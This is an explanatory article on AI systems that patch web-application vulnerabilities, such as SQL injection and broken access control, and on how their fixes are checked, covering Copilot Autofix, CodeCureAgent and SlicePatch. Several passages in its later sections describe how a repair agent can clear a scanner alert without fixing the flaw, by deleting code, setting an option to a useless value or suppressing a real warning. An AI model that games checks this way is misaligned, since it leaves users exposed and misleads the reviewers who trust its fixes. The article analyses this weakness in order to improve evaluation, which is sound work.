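# Automated AI Repair of Security Vulnerabilities in Web Application Code, and How the Fixes Are Evaluated

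## Web vulnerabilities and the two demands on a patch

Automated vulnerability repair is the use of software to remove a known security flaw from a program's source code. Most recent systems rewrite the code with a large language model, a program trained on text and code that can generate new code. For web applications, such as online shops and patient portals, a system usually starts from a report of a flaw, looks for the code responsible, rewrites it and runs some check on the result. Whether the flaw counts as fixed depends on that check. A patched online shop may withstand the reported attack but remain vulnerable to a close variant, or the patch may stop the attack only by preventing customers from buying anything.

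### How the flaws arise

A browser and a web application exchange text. When a clerk types a surname into a search box, the browser sends the server a request containing the surname and usually a cookie, a short token that ties the request to the clerk's session (everything the clerk does between logging in and logging out). To find the matching customers, the application writes a command in SQL, the language used to query databases, that selects every row with that surname. The database returns the rows, and the application writes them into a page in HTML, the language of web pages. The browser then displays the page.

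Each of these texts mixes the programmer's instructions with the visitor's data. If the application simply joins the two, nothing in the finished text marks where the data begin and end, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can make data count as instructions. In a database query, this is called SQL injection. *CWE-89*, the entry on this flaw in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives the example of a page that lists a user's own items by name. The query selects items that belong to the logged-in user and match the typed name. An attacker types a name, closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is true of every row, and the page lists everybody's items. On databases that accept several commands at once, the same flaw allows an attacker to delete the table.

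Cross-site scripting is the same mistake made in a web page. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, it can arise when an application relies on untrusted input to construct its output. Suppose a visitor posts a product review that contains a small script, and the shop copies the review into its page unchanged. Every later visitor's browser runs the script as if the shop had written it. Command injection can happen when an application builds a command for the server's operating system, for instance to convert an uploaded picture, and pastes the picture's file name into it. Course notes from Rutgers University also count SQL injection as a form of command injection, and distinguish all such attacks from attacks on memory because the attacker changes which command runs without overwriting anything in the machine's memory.

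Researchers describe an injection flaw as a path through the code. In Wang and Meng's *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, the path leads from a source, where potentially malicious input enters, to a sink, the security-sensitive operation that the input can reach. In the clerk's search, the source is the surname field and the sink is the call that sends SQL to the database. In cross-site scripting, the sink is the code that writes the HTML. A patch can act anywhere along the path, though some places are much better than others.

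In broken access control, the application does something for a person who has no right to ask for it, and the attacker injects no instructions. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases by how fine-grained the missing check is. In the coarsest case, an ordinary user can open a function meant for administrators. In a finer case, a customer viewing invoice 1042 changes the number in the address to 1043 and gets a stranger's invoice. In the finest, a user is allowed to open a record but can also change a field that should be off limits, such as the user's own role. These flaws have no distinctive path from source to sink. In the invoice example, 1043 is an ordinary input, and the code lacks a line comparing the invoice's owner with the person asking.

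Both families are common. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by the non-profit OWASP, puts broken access control first and reports that on average 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one weakness of this type. Injection comes fifth. OWASP describes this category as ranging from cross-site scripting (frequent, low impact) to SQL injection (rarer, high impact). MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks single weaknesses rather than broad categories, and puts cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. Missing authorization rose from ninth place to fourth in a year, and operating-system command injection is now ninth. OWASP cautions that its own data mostly cover what the industry can test automatically.

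### What a repair system has to work with

A disclosed flaw often receives a record in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, with a number and a short description of one vulnerability in one product. For example, CVE-2026-26980 is a critical SQL injection vulnerability in the publishing platform Ghost that let a visitor without an account read arbitrary data from the database. The AI company Anthropic (2026) lists it among the flaws that its Claude models found. The description in a CVE record is rarely enough to determine where the code should change.

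Some vulnerability reports include a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC), a minimal input or script that triggers the flaw. For a web application, this can be a single request or a series of requests beginning with a login. A PoC is good evidence that the flaw exists, but it is only one attack, and a flaw that one request can exploit can usually be exploited by many others.

The repair is a patch, a set of changes to the source code, which programmers store as a list of removed and added lines. To find out whether a patch has broken anything, they run the test suite, a collection of small programs that each give the application some input and compare the result with the expected one. A suite covers only the cases that programmers thought to test, so an online shop's suite may check invoice totals thoroughly but never check whether one customer can open another's invoice.

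### The two demands

A patch has to remove the flaw and leave legitimate behaviour intact. Either demand is easy to meet alone, since one could switch the application off to meet the first or change nothing to meet the second.

The two demands became explicit in research on ordinary bugs. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that repairs C code by making random edits, then keeping and recombining the more successful versions. The program needs a failing "negative" test that exercises the defect and passing "positive" tests that encode required functionality. The search succeeds when a version passes all of them. One example is nullhttpd, a small web server written in C. By sending a request that declared a negative length, an attacker could overflow a region of memory and crash or take over the machine. The negative test sends such a request and then checks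 whether the server is still running.

Le Goues and colleagues point out that this test alone would accept a version that survives the attack by processing no requests. So they add a positive test, which fetches the site's front page and compares it with the correct copy. GenProg concentrates its edits on lines that only the attack reaches. It takes new code only from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it properly in another. This was true in nullhttpd, where the search found a length check in a neighbouring function and copied it over. A final step removed edits that contributed nothing.

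Monperrus (2018), in the survey *Automatic Software Repair*, gave these two roles the more general names of bug oracle and regression oracle. An oracle is anything that decides whether the result of running a program is correct. The bug oracle detects the unwanted behaviour, and the regression oracle checks that the repair has introduced no new bugs. In GenProg the failing test is the bug oracle and the passing tests are the regression oracle, but a formal contract or a person looking at the screen can also fill either role. The same division applies to web code. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching*, a master's thesis from Gothenburg, observe that passing functional tests may not prove that a vulnerability is gone, and that a patch that blocks the exploit may still be unacceptable because it breaks valid use.

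Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every automated check applied to it. A correct patch removes the vulnerability and preserves the intended behaviour. The difference is easiest to see in a very small program.

### One customer search, three patches

Suppose the clerk's application builds its query by pasting the typed surname between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '` + surname + `'`

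SQL uses the apostrophe as its quotation mark. A query containing the name Smith works, but if the name is O'Brien, the database takes the apostrophe after the O as the end of the name, tries to read "Brien" as a command, and returns an error. A programming book on publisher O'Reilly's site shows the same error with an entry for Shaquille O'Neal. An attacker exploits this behaviour by putting valid SQL after the apostrophe.

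Three programmers patch the search. The first deletes every apostrophe from the surname before pasting it into the command. The second switches to a parameterised query, in which the application sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database fixes the command's structure before filling in the placeholder, so no character in the surname can alter that structure. The third makes the page refuse every search.

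| Surname in the request | Before any patch | Delete apostrophes | Parameterised query | Reject every search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (legitimate) | Lists the Smiths | Lists the Smiths | Lists the Smiths | Refuses |
| O'Brien (legitimate) | Database error | Looks for "OBrien", misses the O'Briens | Lists the O'Briens | Refuses |
| Hostile: closes the quotation, adds a condition true of every row | Lists every customer | Finds nobody | Finds nobody | Refuses |
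| Hostile: closes the quotation, adds a command to delete the table | Deletes the table on some databases | Finds nobody | Finds nobody | Refuses |
| **Is the flaw gone?** | No | Yes, in this field | Yes | Yes |
| **Do legitimate searches work?** | Smith only | Smith only | Yes | No |

Only the parameterised query meets both demands. Whether an evaluator notices this depends on which rows of the table they test. All three patches pass if the evaluator tries only the hostile requests. Adding the input Smith exposes the patch that refuses every request, which fails in the same way as the nullhttpd server that answers no requests. Only the input O'Brien distinguishes the parameterised query from the patch that deletes apostrophes.

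The regression oracle, as Monperrus describes it, consists of checks that the program already satisfies before the repair. The search for O'Brien failed before the repair, so it isn't one of those checks, and a patch that deletes apostrophes breaks nothing that used to work. The patch even counts as a repair by GenProg's definition if the failing test is one hostile surname and the passing test is Smith. It would fail only if someone knew that the search should find O'Briens and wrote a test for that. Monperrus defines a bug as a deviation from *expected* behaviour, and prefers "expected" to "intended" because the user's viewpoint is what matters. By that standard, the application had two bugs with a single cause, and the parameterised query fixed both by removing that cause.

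MITRE objects to stripping apostrophes for much the same reason. In a form that saves names, doing so may reduce the risk of injection, but it puts the wrong name in the record. MITRE also warns that lists of forbidden characters leave gaps, because attackers can target fields that the query does not put in quotation marks. If the clerk can also search by customer number, the code may well insert the number without quotation marks, and an attack there needs no apostrophe. A patch that stops the known attack but leaves such a route open is an incomplete fix. Parameterised queries can also fail, when a programmer uses one to call a procedure inside the database that builds its own query by pasting strings together.

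### Why web code is harder to check than C or C++

Much of the research on automated vulnerability repair concerns C and C++ programs, where the typical security flaw is a memory error. C leaves it to the programmer to keep each piece of data within the space set aside for it, and a program that writes past the end often crashes. If it does not crash, AddressSanitizer, a tool that developers build into a test version of the program, can catch the bad access and report its location. Wang and Meng stress that such a tool works the same way across codebases. A repair system can attach it to almost any C program, replay the PoC and get a usable bug oracle without understanding what the program is for.

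The clerk's search gives no such signal. When the attack succeeds, the server keeps running, the database executes a valid query, and the browser displays a well-formed page that lists every customer. Detecting this failure requires knowing how many customers the page should have listed. Wang and Meng note that developers also write their own validation code to suit each application, so there is no standard mechanism for a repair system to monitor.

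C's advantage applies only to the first demand. AddressSanitizer detects bad memory accesses on the inputs that somebody tries, and it would have reported no error in the version of nullhttpd that served no pages. A C program needs tests for the second demand as much as a web application does.

In web applications, whether a request is an attack can also depend on the circumstances. A request for invoice 1043 is legitimate from the customer who owes the money and an attack from anybody else, and the two requests can be identical except for the cookie. Liu and colleagues point out that whether the flaw shows depends on the state of the session, the roles of the users and the initial contents of the database, so they gave each of the 46 access-control flaws they studied its own sandboxed running environment. They also note that the same access may be a vulnerability in one application and normal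 service in another. The rule that would distinguish the two is seldom written down, and often the only real specification is the source code, whose correctness is in question.

The code behind a given behaviour can also be spread across many places. Liu and Xie mention routes (the rules that match an address to a piece of code), login checks, database models, page templates and deployment settings, which may combine to cause a flaw that no single line contains. PHP runs 73.1% of websites, according to a figure Wang and Meng cite, and a PHP program can determine which file to load or which function to call while it is running. A tool that only reads the code therefore has to allow for every possibility, including many that never occur.

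Existing tests would help with the second demand, but often there are none. Wang and Meng surveyed 12 web applications commonly studied in earlier research, and many had no usable test suite. The same paper cites a survey in which only 1% of studies of program repair with language models targeted PHP. In several places, results on C programs therefore have to substitute for missing evidence on web code. Those results deserve somewhat less weight, especially where the patches were evaluated with a memory checker.

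### The backlog

Interest in automating all this has grown because AI systems now find flaws faster than people repair them. Liu and colleagues give 48,185 as the number of CVE records published in 2025, a record at the time. By 13 November 2026 the year's count of disclosed vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*

Anthropic publishes a tally of the flaws its own models find in open-source software. As of 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the unpatched flaws were reported recently, and 3,225 of the reports were sent without outside review and may include false alarms. Most of the flaws published so far are memory errors, though the list also includes flaws in the web applications Joomla, TYPO3, Mastodon and Ghost. The patch count is also uncertain,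 because the security firm VulnCheck found that an earlier edition gave 421 patched flaws in its headline figure and 202 in its detailed ledger.

Hurried patching can also do harm. In the week before Hendrix and Faler wrote, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, and they cite reporting suggesting that the rush to patch was breaking systems.

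## Repair from a static-analysis alert, and what a cleared alert shows

A static analyser inspects source code without running it and raises an alert wherever the code matches a rule for a suspected flaw. Many repair systems use the analyser twice, first to find the flaw and then to check the patch. If the second scan raises no alert, the system counts the flaw as fixed.

WAP (Web Application Protection), which Medeiros, Neves and Correia presented in 2014, was an early tool that started from such a scan, before language models could write useful code. It read the source code of PHP applications and traced untrusted input from source to sink. A classifier trained on human-labelled examples set aside the paths that were probably false alarms. On the remaining paths, WAP inserted calls to sanitising functions, which neutralise dangerous characters in the input. It used fixed rules to choose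 the function for each type of sink, such as an SQL query or HTML output.

In the clerk's customer search, a function that escapes apostrophes (marks them as ordinary characters) would stop the attack on the surname field and let the clerk find customers named O'Brien, but the unquoted customer number would remain open to attack. Someone also has to write a repair rule for each kind of flaw. Liu and Xie observe that repair tools for web code often handled only flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and that many worked only with particular languages or frameworks, especially PHP. A language model can attempt a repair even when no one has written a rule for it.

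### From the rule to a proposed patch

The best-documented commercial system is Copilot Autofix, which GitHub launched in November 2023. It starts from alerts raised by CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which treats a codebase as data and runs each rule as a query on it. GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) explains how the first version, for JavaScript and TypeScript, turned an alert into a patch.

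Suppose the clerk's search is written in JavaScript. CodeQL's rule for SQL injection looks for a path by which untrusted data can reach a database query without being sanitised. It finds one here and raises an alert at the sink, the line that sends the query. The alert also lists the steps along the path, from the surname in the request, through any functions that pass it along, to the place where the application inserts it between quotation marks.

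Copilot Autofix builds a prompt from this alert. The prompt contains a general explanation of SQL injection from the rule's documentation, usually with an example fix, along with the alert message, excerpts of the code along the path, and instructions for formatting the answer. It never includes the whole application. Heuristics choose the lines around each location and keep the imports and definitions at the top of the file, since a fix often has to add to them. GitHub allows the model to edit only the code in the prompt, to stop it from inventing the rest. These excerpts are probably enough for the clerk's search, because a parameterised query replaces code at or near the sink. The restriction would be a handicap if the best repair belonged in a shared function that the path did not touch.

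GitHub first considered asking the model for an ordinary diff, but models are bad at arithmetic and often get the line numbers wrong. Instead, the model writes a "before" block and an "after" block for each edit. The software searches the file for the code that most resembles the "before" block, which allows for small mistakes in indentation or punctuation. It then checks the edited code for syntax errors, undefined names and mismatched types. If the patch needs a new package, such as a sanitising library, the software confirms that the package exists and looks for known vulnerabilities in it.

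The developer sees the patch and a short explanation of it in a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it is merged into the main code. The developer can accept, edit or dismiss the patch.

To measure whether the patches worked, GitHub collected more than 1,400 alerts from open-source projects, covering 63 CodeQL rules. It chose only alerts in code that the project's own tests exercise. An automated test harness applied each patch unedited, ran CodeQL again and ran the tests. GitHub counted a patch as successful if it met four conditions:

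- the original alert disappeared;
- no new CodeQL alerts appeared;
- the patch caused no syntax errors;
- no test in the repository changed its outcome.

In Monperrus's terms, the rescan is the bug oracle and the tests are the regression oracle. The last condition is a little too strict if read literally, because a failing test that starts to pass counts as a changed outcome. If the clerk's application had a failing test that searched for O'Brien, a parameterised query would make it pass, and the harness would reject the best of the three patches.

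GitHub reports that work on the prompts and heuristics tripled the success rate and cut the computation needed to a sixth. It does not give the rate, which could have risen from 10% to 30% or from 30% to 90%. The product's current documentation, *What is an Application Card?*, describes a test set of over 2,300 alerts. GitHub says that for "many" of them, a developer could commit the patch unchanged. GitHub's staff also inspect a sample of the successful patches by hand. They found that many of the failures were nearly correct.

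According to the same document, a patch may leave the vulnerability in place, remove only part of it, introduce a new one or change what the program does. GitHub writes that the system "has no understanding of the programmer's intent". The system may also add a package that the model made up, with a name so plausible that someone else has already published a package under it. GitHub therefore asks customers to have good tests and to review every suggestion. If a web application has no usable tests, reviewers have to find broken behaviour by reading the code.

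GitHub's other published figures concern coverage and speed. *Copilot Autofix is available for more code scanning alerts* (2025) describes an extension to a group of alerts that makes up 29% of all CodeQL alerts. Patches for that group rose by 270%, and the number of alerts with an available patch rose by 8% overall. In *Found means fixed*, written when the product ran on GPT-4o, GitHub advertises security work "more than three times faster". Neither coverage nor speed helps much in judging correctness, since a wrong patch can also be fast.

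### An agent that rescans its own patch

Copilot Autofix makes one suggestion and stops. Its successor, Agentic Autofix, uses a language model as an agent, which reads files, runs tools and revises its own edits in a loop. GitHub released a public preview in July 2026, and *Agentic autofix GitHub* (Blanco, 2026) dates the general release to 15 October. According to GitHub's documentation, *About autofix for code scanning*, the model is OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

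A developer starts by assigning an alert to the agent. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes how the agent then explores relevant files anywhere in the codebase, writes a patch and runs CodeQL again. If the alert is still there, the agent revises the patch. It then opens a draft pull request explaining what it changed, why the change closes the alert and how it checked the fix. This usually takes two to four minutes. The agent could find the shared function that the older system's excerpts would have left out.

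According to the July announcement, the agent reruns "the original analysis", but the documentation states that it reruns CodeQL with the default set of rules. It therefore cannot confirm a repair if the alert came from a customer's own rule or from CodeQL's extended security set, because the second scan would not have flagged the unpatched code either. GitHub also does not guarantee the quality of patches for alerts from other companies' tools.

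Marcelo Oliveira, GitHub's vice president for product management, adds that the agent runs the project's tests. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, he also says that teams using the tool fix their backlog of security alerts at four times the rate of people without it. That figure comes from the older Copilot Autofix and measures the rate of repair, with no separate check on whether the repairs were correct. Neither the July announcement nor the documentation gives a success rate for the agent.

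Microsoft offers a version for Azure DevOps, its code-management platform. Jiang (2026) explains in *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* that a team can write instructions for the agent, such as to use the team's approved input-validation function. The team still decides what to merge. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub's Security Autofix Agent Now Remembers What It Fixed* that since September the agent on GitHub can also store the patterns of its past fixes and reuse them on later alerts. This should make patches more consistent, but the agent could also repeat a poor fix that happened to clear an alert.

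After a person approves and merges the patch, the analyser closes the alert. Microsoft (2026) writes of the Azure preview that once the next CodeQL scan completes, "the alert resolves on its own". This removes an entry from the team's list of open flaws, regardless of why the analyser stopped reporting it.

### Repairs that need an unfamiliar ingredient

Models do well on common alerts because their training data contain many examples of the repair. They do worse when the repair depends on an obscure setting or on a function that only one company uses. *PredicateFix* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the analyser's own rules to look for the setting or function that the repair needs.

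Their main example is CVE-2020-13946, a flaw in the database software Cassandra. A remote-management service accepted any type of object as login credentials, which could let attackers run malicious code while the server unpacked the object. The developers fixed it with a setting that restricts credentials to text. Very few programs use this setting, and a search of GitHub found only 87 Java snippets that contain it.

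GPT-4o failed to find the repair. Given the alert and twenty lines of surrounding code, it deleted an existing setting and broke the program. When the researchers added CodeQL's documentation for the rule, it used a setting that requires Java 10 or later, but Cassandra had to run on Java 8. Searching for similar-looking code did not help either, because the closest match shared variable names with the vulnerable code but was irrelevant to the repair.

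The rule names the correct setting. A CodeQL rule consists largely of predicates, conditions that are true or false of a piece of code. One predicate in this rule is true wherever a program sets one of two options that restrict credentials, and the rule raises an alert if a program starts the management service without either one. But the rule is 89 lines long and gives only the setting's name, and GPT-4o did no better when given the full rule. It overrode the whole login mechanism and left a placeholder comment where the replacement should have been.

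PredicateFix uses the predicate to search a collection of clean code for an example that the model can follow. To see whether an example is relevant, it reverses the predicate, so that the rule now objects to programs that *do* set the option. A suitable example has to pass three checks:

1. The predicate is true of some part of the example.
2. With the predicate reversed, the alert on the vulnerable code disappears.
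3. With the predicate reversed, an alert of the same type appears on the code containing the example.

The second check confirms that this predicate is the reason for the alert. The third excludes code that uses the same option for an unrelated purpose, because the rule would not flag it. In the Cassandra case, the search finds a few lines that set the option to the correct value. With these lines in the prompt, even the smaller GPT-4o mini writes a correct patch.

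Xiao and colleagues tested the method with several models, on alerts from CodeQL and an analyser for Go. The number of correct repairs rose by 27.1% to 72.5%, depending on the model. These are relative gains, so a model that repaired 40 alerts without help would repair 51 to 69 with the method. They built their benchmark from 6,027 CVE records, and more than 60% of its alert types appear only once, which suggests that rare repairs are a large part of the problem.

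Stronger models released since then have probably learned some of the obscure settings that GPT-4o had not. They cannot have learned a company's private functions, so the method should still help with those, as long as somebody in the company has already used them correctly. Jiang's written instructions serve the same purpose, but a person has to know in advance what the agent will need.

### Deciding whether the warning is real

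All these systems assume that the alert is right. Static analysers raise many false alarms, and repairing one can do damage. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) gives an example from Nukkit, a Java project. The analyser SonarQube flagged a private field as unused and recommended removing it, but an add-on called Lombok was generating code that used the field, and the generated code does not appear in the source file. Removing the field would have broken the program.

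CodeCureAgent therefore splits the work between two agents. The first reads the rule's documentation, looks through the codebase and decides whether the warning is real. The second repairs the code if the warning is real and suppresses the warning if it is a false alarm. Programmers usually suppress a warning with an annotation or comment that makes the analyser skip that code.

In another of the paper's examples, SonarQube flags a field that any other class can change. The rule's documentation suggests either making the field constant or hiding it behind functions that read and write it. The right choice depends on whether the value ever needs to change, so the first agent has to find which code uses the field. It decides after twelve rounds of reading and searching. Hiding the field then requires edits in every file that used it directly, and careless names for the new functions also trigger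 a second SonarQube rule, about naming.

CodeCureAgent checks each patch by building the project, rerunning SonarQube to confirm that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and running the tests. If a check fails, the agent gets a description of the failure and tries again.

Joos and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 Java projects. For 96.8% of them, it produced a patch that passed all three checks. Two earlier systems that use language models, iSMELL and CORE, did so for 62.8% and 67.6%. Each warning took about four minutes and cost about 2.9 cents. The agent judged 30.4% of the warnings to be false alarms.

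The researchers then inspected 291 cases by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the data, and judged 86.3% of the fixes correct. The drop from 96.8% may be because people apply a stricter standard than the automatic checks, because sampling one case per rule gives more weight to unusual warnings, or both.

The 96.8% also covers more than security repair. It includes SonarQube's warnings about vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and "code smells", meaning code that works but is untidy or hard to maintain. SonarQube classes the warning about the exposed field as a code smell, and the unused field in Nukkit is also only untidy. Repairing either is a different task from closing a path that an attacker can use. CodeCureAgent's results are good evidence that an agent can cheaply clear a wide range of warnings without failing a project's tests, but much weaker evidence about web vulnerabilities.

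### Whether a written report helps

An alert directs a repair system to a location in the code. A model can also describe a flaw itself before it attempts a repair. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, studied this approach on three runnable web applications written in Python, JavaScript and PHP. All three are versions of the same course platform, where teachers set assignments and students submit them.

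The applications came with 37 functional tests, which carry out ordinary tasks such as logging in or joining a course, and 26 security tests, which attempt attacks such as opening another course's data. At the start, every functional test passed and every security test failed.

The model received each failing security test with some relevant code. It first wrote a report that explained the failure, identified the responsible part of the application and set out a plan. It then wrote the smallest patch to carry it out. Cheng reran the security test with all the functional tests, and counted a repair only if the attack failed and nothing else broke.

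The study compared a baseline with no repairs, a single-pass variant in which the model had one attempt, and an iterative variant in which it could make a second. For the second attempt, the model also had the result of the first and extra files that its report had mentioned or implied. The table gives the number of successful repairs, which was zero throughout for the baseline.

| Application | Security tests | ChatGPT-5, one attempt | ChatGPT-5, up to two | GLM-5, one attempt | GLM-5, up to two |
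|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| JavaScript | 13 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| PHP | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **26** | **8** | **17** | **8** | **20** |

The second attempt more than doubled both models' scores. The cause is unclear because the models received the test result and the extra code together, and a second try alone might have helped. The samples are also small. In the PHP application, one repair changes the score by 17 percentage points. Three further repairs stopped the attack but broke a functional test, and a study that ran only the security tests would have counted them as successes.

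Every report contained a usable plan, including all seven that ChatGPT-5 wrote for the Python application, where its first attempts all failed. But the plans often pointed to the wrong place. After one attempt, the two models together had 36 failures, and in 32 of them the patch had changed the wrong part of the code. After the second attempt, 12 failures remained, 9 of them with the same problem.

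Reports that named more files did not lead to more repairs. In JavaScript, GLM-5 named two files per report on average and repaired three of the 13 flaws at the first attempt, while ChatGPT-5 named fewer and repaired seven. The PHP reports named no files, yet GLM-5 eventually repaired five of the six flaws, perhaps because the prompt already contained the right code.

When Cheng gave the models only a general description of the platform and asked for likely risks, they named eight to ten of OWASP's ten categories. Such a long list does little to identify the risks of a particular application, and the security tests cover only seven categories.

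In every variant, the model attempted repairs only with a report, so the study does not show whether writing one helps. Its results show that a confident, well-organised report can give the wrong location. A CodeQL alert, by contrast, points to a path that exists in the code, even if that path is harmless.

Cheng's measure of success also differs from GitHub's. A security test checks the application's response to a request, so it passes only if the application's behaviour has changed. A scan checks the code, so its result can change while the behaviour stays the same.

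### Why an alert disappears

Sometimes an alert disappears because the repair fixed the flaw. Once the clerk's search uses a parameterised query, the SQL injection rule no longer matches the code. But the rule detects a pattern, and a change can remove that pattern without fixing the flaw.

The crudest way to clear an alert is to delete the code. Xiao and colleagues describe this in the collections of past patches that other repair systems use as examples for their models. Researchers build these collections from commits after which an alert disappeared, but many of those commits had nothing to do with the flaw. A programmer had deleted the function or rewritten it to use a different programming interface. Deletion is a good repair if nobody needs the function, but if customers do need it, only a test that calls the function will reveal the damage. GitHub's harness includes only alerts in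 code with test coverage, whereas a customer's application may have no tests for the code that raised the alert.

A fix that switches to a different interface is harder to judge. The new interface may be safer than the old one, or it may be equally dangerous but not covered by the rule. In the second case, the scan raises no alert, the application works and the tests pass, so the fix meets all four of GitHub's conditions even though the flaw remains.

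The Cassandra rule has such a gap because it checks whether the program sets one of the two options, but not the value. Xiao and colleagues consider this reasonable because a program that sets the option is usually safe. That assumption is fair for programmers who looked up the option to restrict credentials, but less reliable for an agent that revises its patch until the alert disappears, since setting the right option to a useless value would also satisfy the rule.

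If an alert was false, clearing it does not show that the code is more secure. SonarQube's warning about Nukkit would disappear if someone deleted the field, which would break the program, or upgraded to SonarQube 10.6, which makes an exception for code that uses Lombok in this way. Scans from before and after a patch are therefore comparable only if they use the same analyser version and the same rules. Agentic Autofix does not always meet this condition, because it checks patches with the default rules even when other rules produced the alert.

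Suppressing an alert clears it without changing the program's behaviour, which is the right result for a false alarm. But in the 291 cases that Joos and colleagues inspected, 8.2% of the verdicts on whether a warning was real were wrong. When the agent mistakes a real flaw for a false alarm and suppresses the warning, the project still builds, the analyser no longer reports the flaw and every test passes. CodeCureAgent's own checks therefore cannot catch the mistake, and a count of plausible fixes includes it.

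An alert can also remain after a correct repair. A patch may pass the surname through a company's own validation function, which works but which the rule does not recognise as a safeguard. An agent that treats the scan as final will then keep changing code that is already fixed.

Finally, an analyser may have missed a flaw from the start. CodeQL does not cover PHP or JSP, a way of writing web pages in Java. In October 2026 GitHub introduced a separate AI-based scanner for these and other gaps. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) describes the scanner's findings as advisory, which means they cannot block a merge. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), the scanner also finds flaws that rules can miss in languages that CodeQL covers.

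Liu and Xie provide independent evidence of such misses. In three repositories with known flaws, their agents found more of the flaws than CodeQL, Semgrep (another static analyser) and ZAP (a scanner that probes a running application). The difference was largest for flaws that can be recognised only by reading several files together or understanding the application's design. The missing ownership check on the invoice page may well be one of these. If the analyser raised no alert about that page before the patch, the lack of an alert afterwards is no evidence that the patch worked.

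## Repair from a replayed attack

A repair system can also start from a working attack. Replaying the attack shows which code it runs, and the same attack can later test the patch. This approach is common for C and C++ programs. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes an agent whose patches must compile with AddressSanitizer, prevent the crash when the proof-of-concept input is replayed, and pass the project's existing tests. *PATCHAGENT*, by Yu, Guo and colleagues, also starts from an input that triggers the flaw and relies on existing tests to show that the patch broke nothing.

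PHP applications have no equivalent of AddressSanitizer and often no tests. Wang and Meng built SlicePatch, a repair system for PHP, to work without either. SlicePatch replays the attack to find the relevant code, has a model rewrite it, and then compares the application's behaviour before and after the patch.

### Recording the attack

SlicePatch needs a proof-of-concept script that states the type of flaw, the web address, the kind of request and the parameters that carry the attack. It runs the script against the unpatched application while Xdebug, a debugging extension for PHP, records the files and functions that run. SlicePatch then discards the rest of the code, but it keeps a whole function if any part of it ran. From a class, which bundles related functions and data, it keeps the functions that ran, the data and a few special functions that PHP calls automatically.

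The recording also contains the names of files, classes and functions that PHP determines only at runtime. Where a variable stands in for a name, SlicePatch looks up the name the variable held during the attack and writes it into a working copy of the code. For example, `new $class()` becomes `new ConcreteClass()`. SlicePatch marks every such line as artificial and removes it before the model writes a patch, because the model might otherwise wrongly treat it as the programmer's code.

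Wang and Meng illustrate this with a simplified application in the style of WordPress, the blogging and publishing platform. WordPress relies heavily on hooks. A programmer registers a function under the name of an event, and WordPress calls every function registered under that name when the event occurs. In the example, an attacker exploits an SQL injection flaw by saving a post:

1. A general-purpose call, `call_user_func()`, runs a function whose name is not fixed in the code. The recording identifies it as `wp_insert_post()`.
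2. That function triggers a hook through `apply_filters()`. The recording identifies two functions registered on the hook, `DataProcessor::process()` and `log_post_act()`.
3. The flaw is in `process()`, which does too little to neutralise the input.

SlicePatch replaces the two indirect calls with direct ones, which gives it an unbroken path from the request to the flaw. It also removes all the code the attack never reached, including the functions `update_option()` and `checkAuth()` and a file that handles comments.

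### Tracing back from the vulnerable line

Most of the recorded code is still irrelevant, since saving a post involves many steps unrelated to the flaw. SlicePatch therefore asks the model to suggest which lines are vulnerable. The model first receives the PoC and a list of the remaining files, and picks the file most likely to contain the flaw. It then reads that file and either names the lines that might be the sink or picks another file.

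SlicePatch works backwards from the nominated lines using two graphs. In the control-flow graph, an arrow leads from each statement to the statements that can run next, including those in other functions. In the data-dependence graph, an arrow leads from a statement that sets a value to a statement that uses it. Following the arrows backwards from a nominated line *t* gives the set

R(*t*) = {statements that can reach *t* by control flow} ∪ {statements that can reach *t* by data flow}.

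The functions containing these statements make up the program slice, the part of the program that can affect the chosen line. Slicing tools often keep only the individual statements, but SlicePatch keeps whole functions so that the slice is still valid PHP. If a function's class inherits from another class, SlicePatch also includes the inherited versions of the function.

In the WordPress-style example, `log_post_act()` ran during the attack but is not on any backward path from the vulnerable line in `process()`. SlicePatch removes it and the file that contains it, leaving only the path from `apply_filters()` to `process()`.

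OpenEMR, a medical records system, has about 1.84 million lines of code. Recording cuts this to 16,100 lines, and slicing then cuts it to 1,486. The smallest application in the study, a login system of about 1,000 lines, shrinks to 192.

A slice can also leave out useful code, such as the application's own function for cleaning input. If the attack never called that function, it will not be in the slice, and the model cannot easily reuse it. The excerpts in GitHub's first version of Copilot Autofix had the same weakness.

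### Writing the patch and putting it in place

The prompt contains the type of flaw, the PoC, the slice and reports on any earlier failed patches. The model returns the vulnerable snippet, a replacement for it and a short explanation.

As in Copilot Autofix, the model in SlicePatch does not write a diff. Wrong line numbers also spoiled many otherwise sensible patches in the study by Liu and colleagues, although the models could usually correct them when given the error message. Diffs pose a further problem for SlicePatch because its model receives files with most of their contents missing, so even correctly counted line numbers would be wrong for the original.

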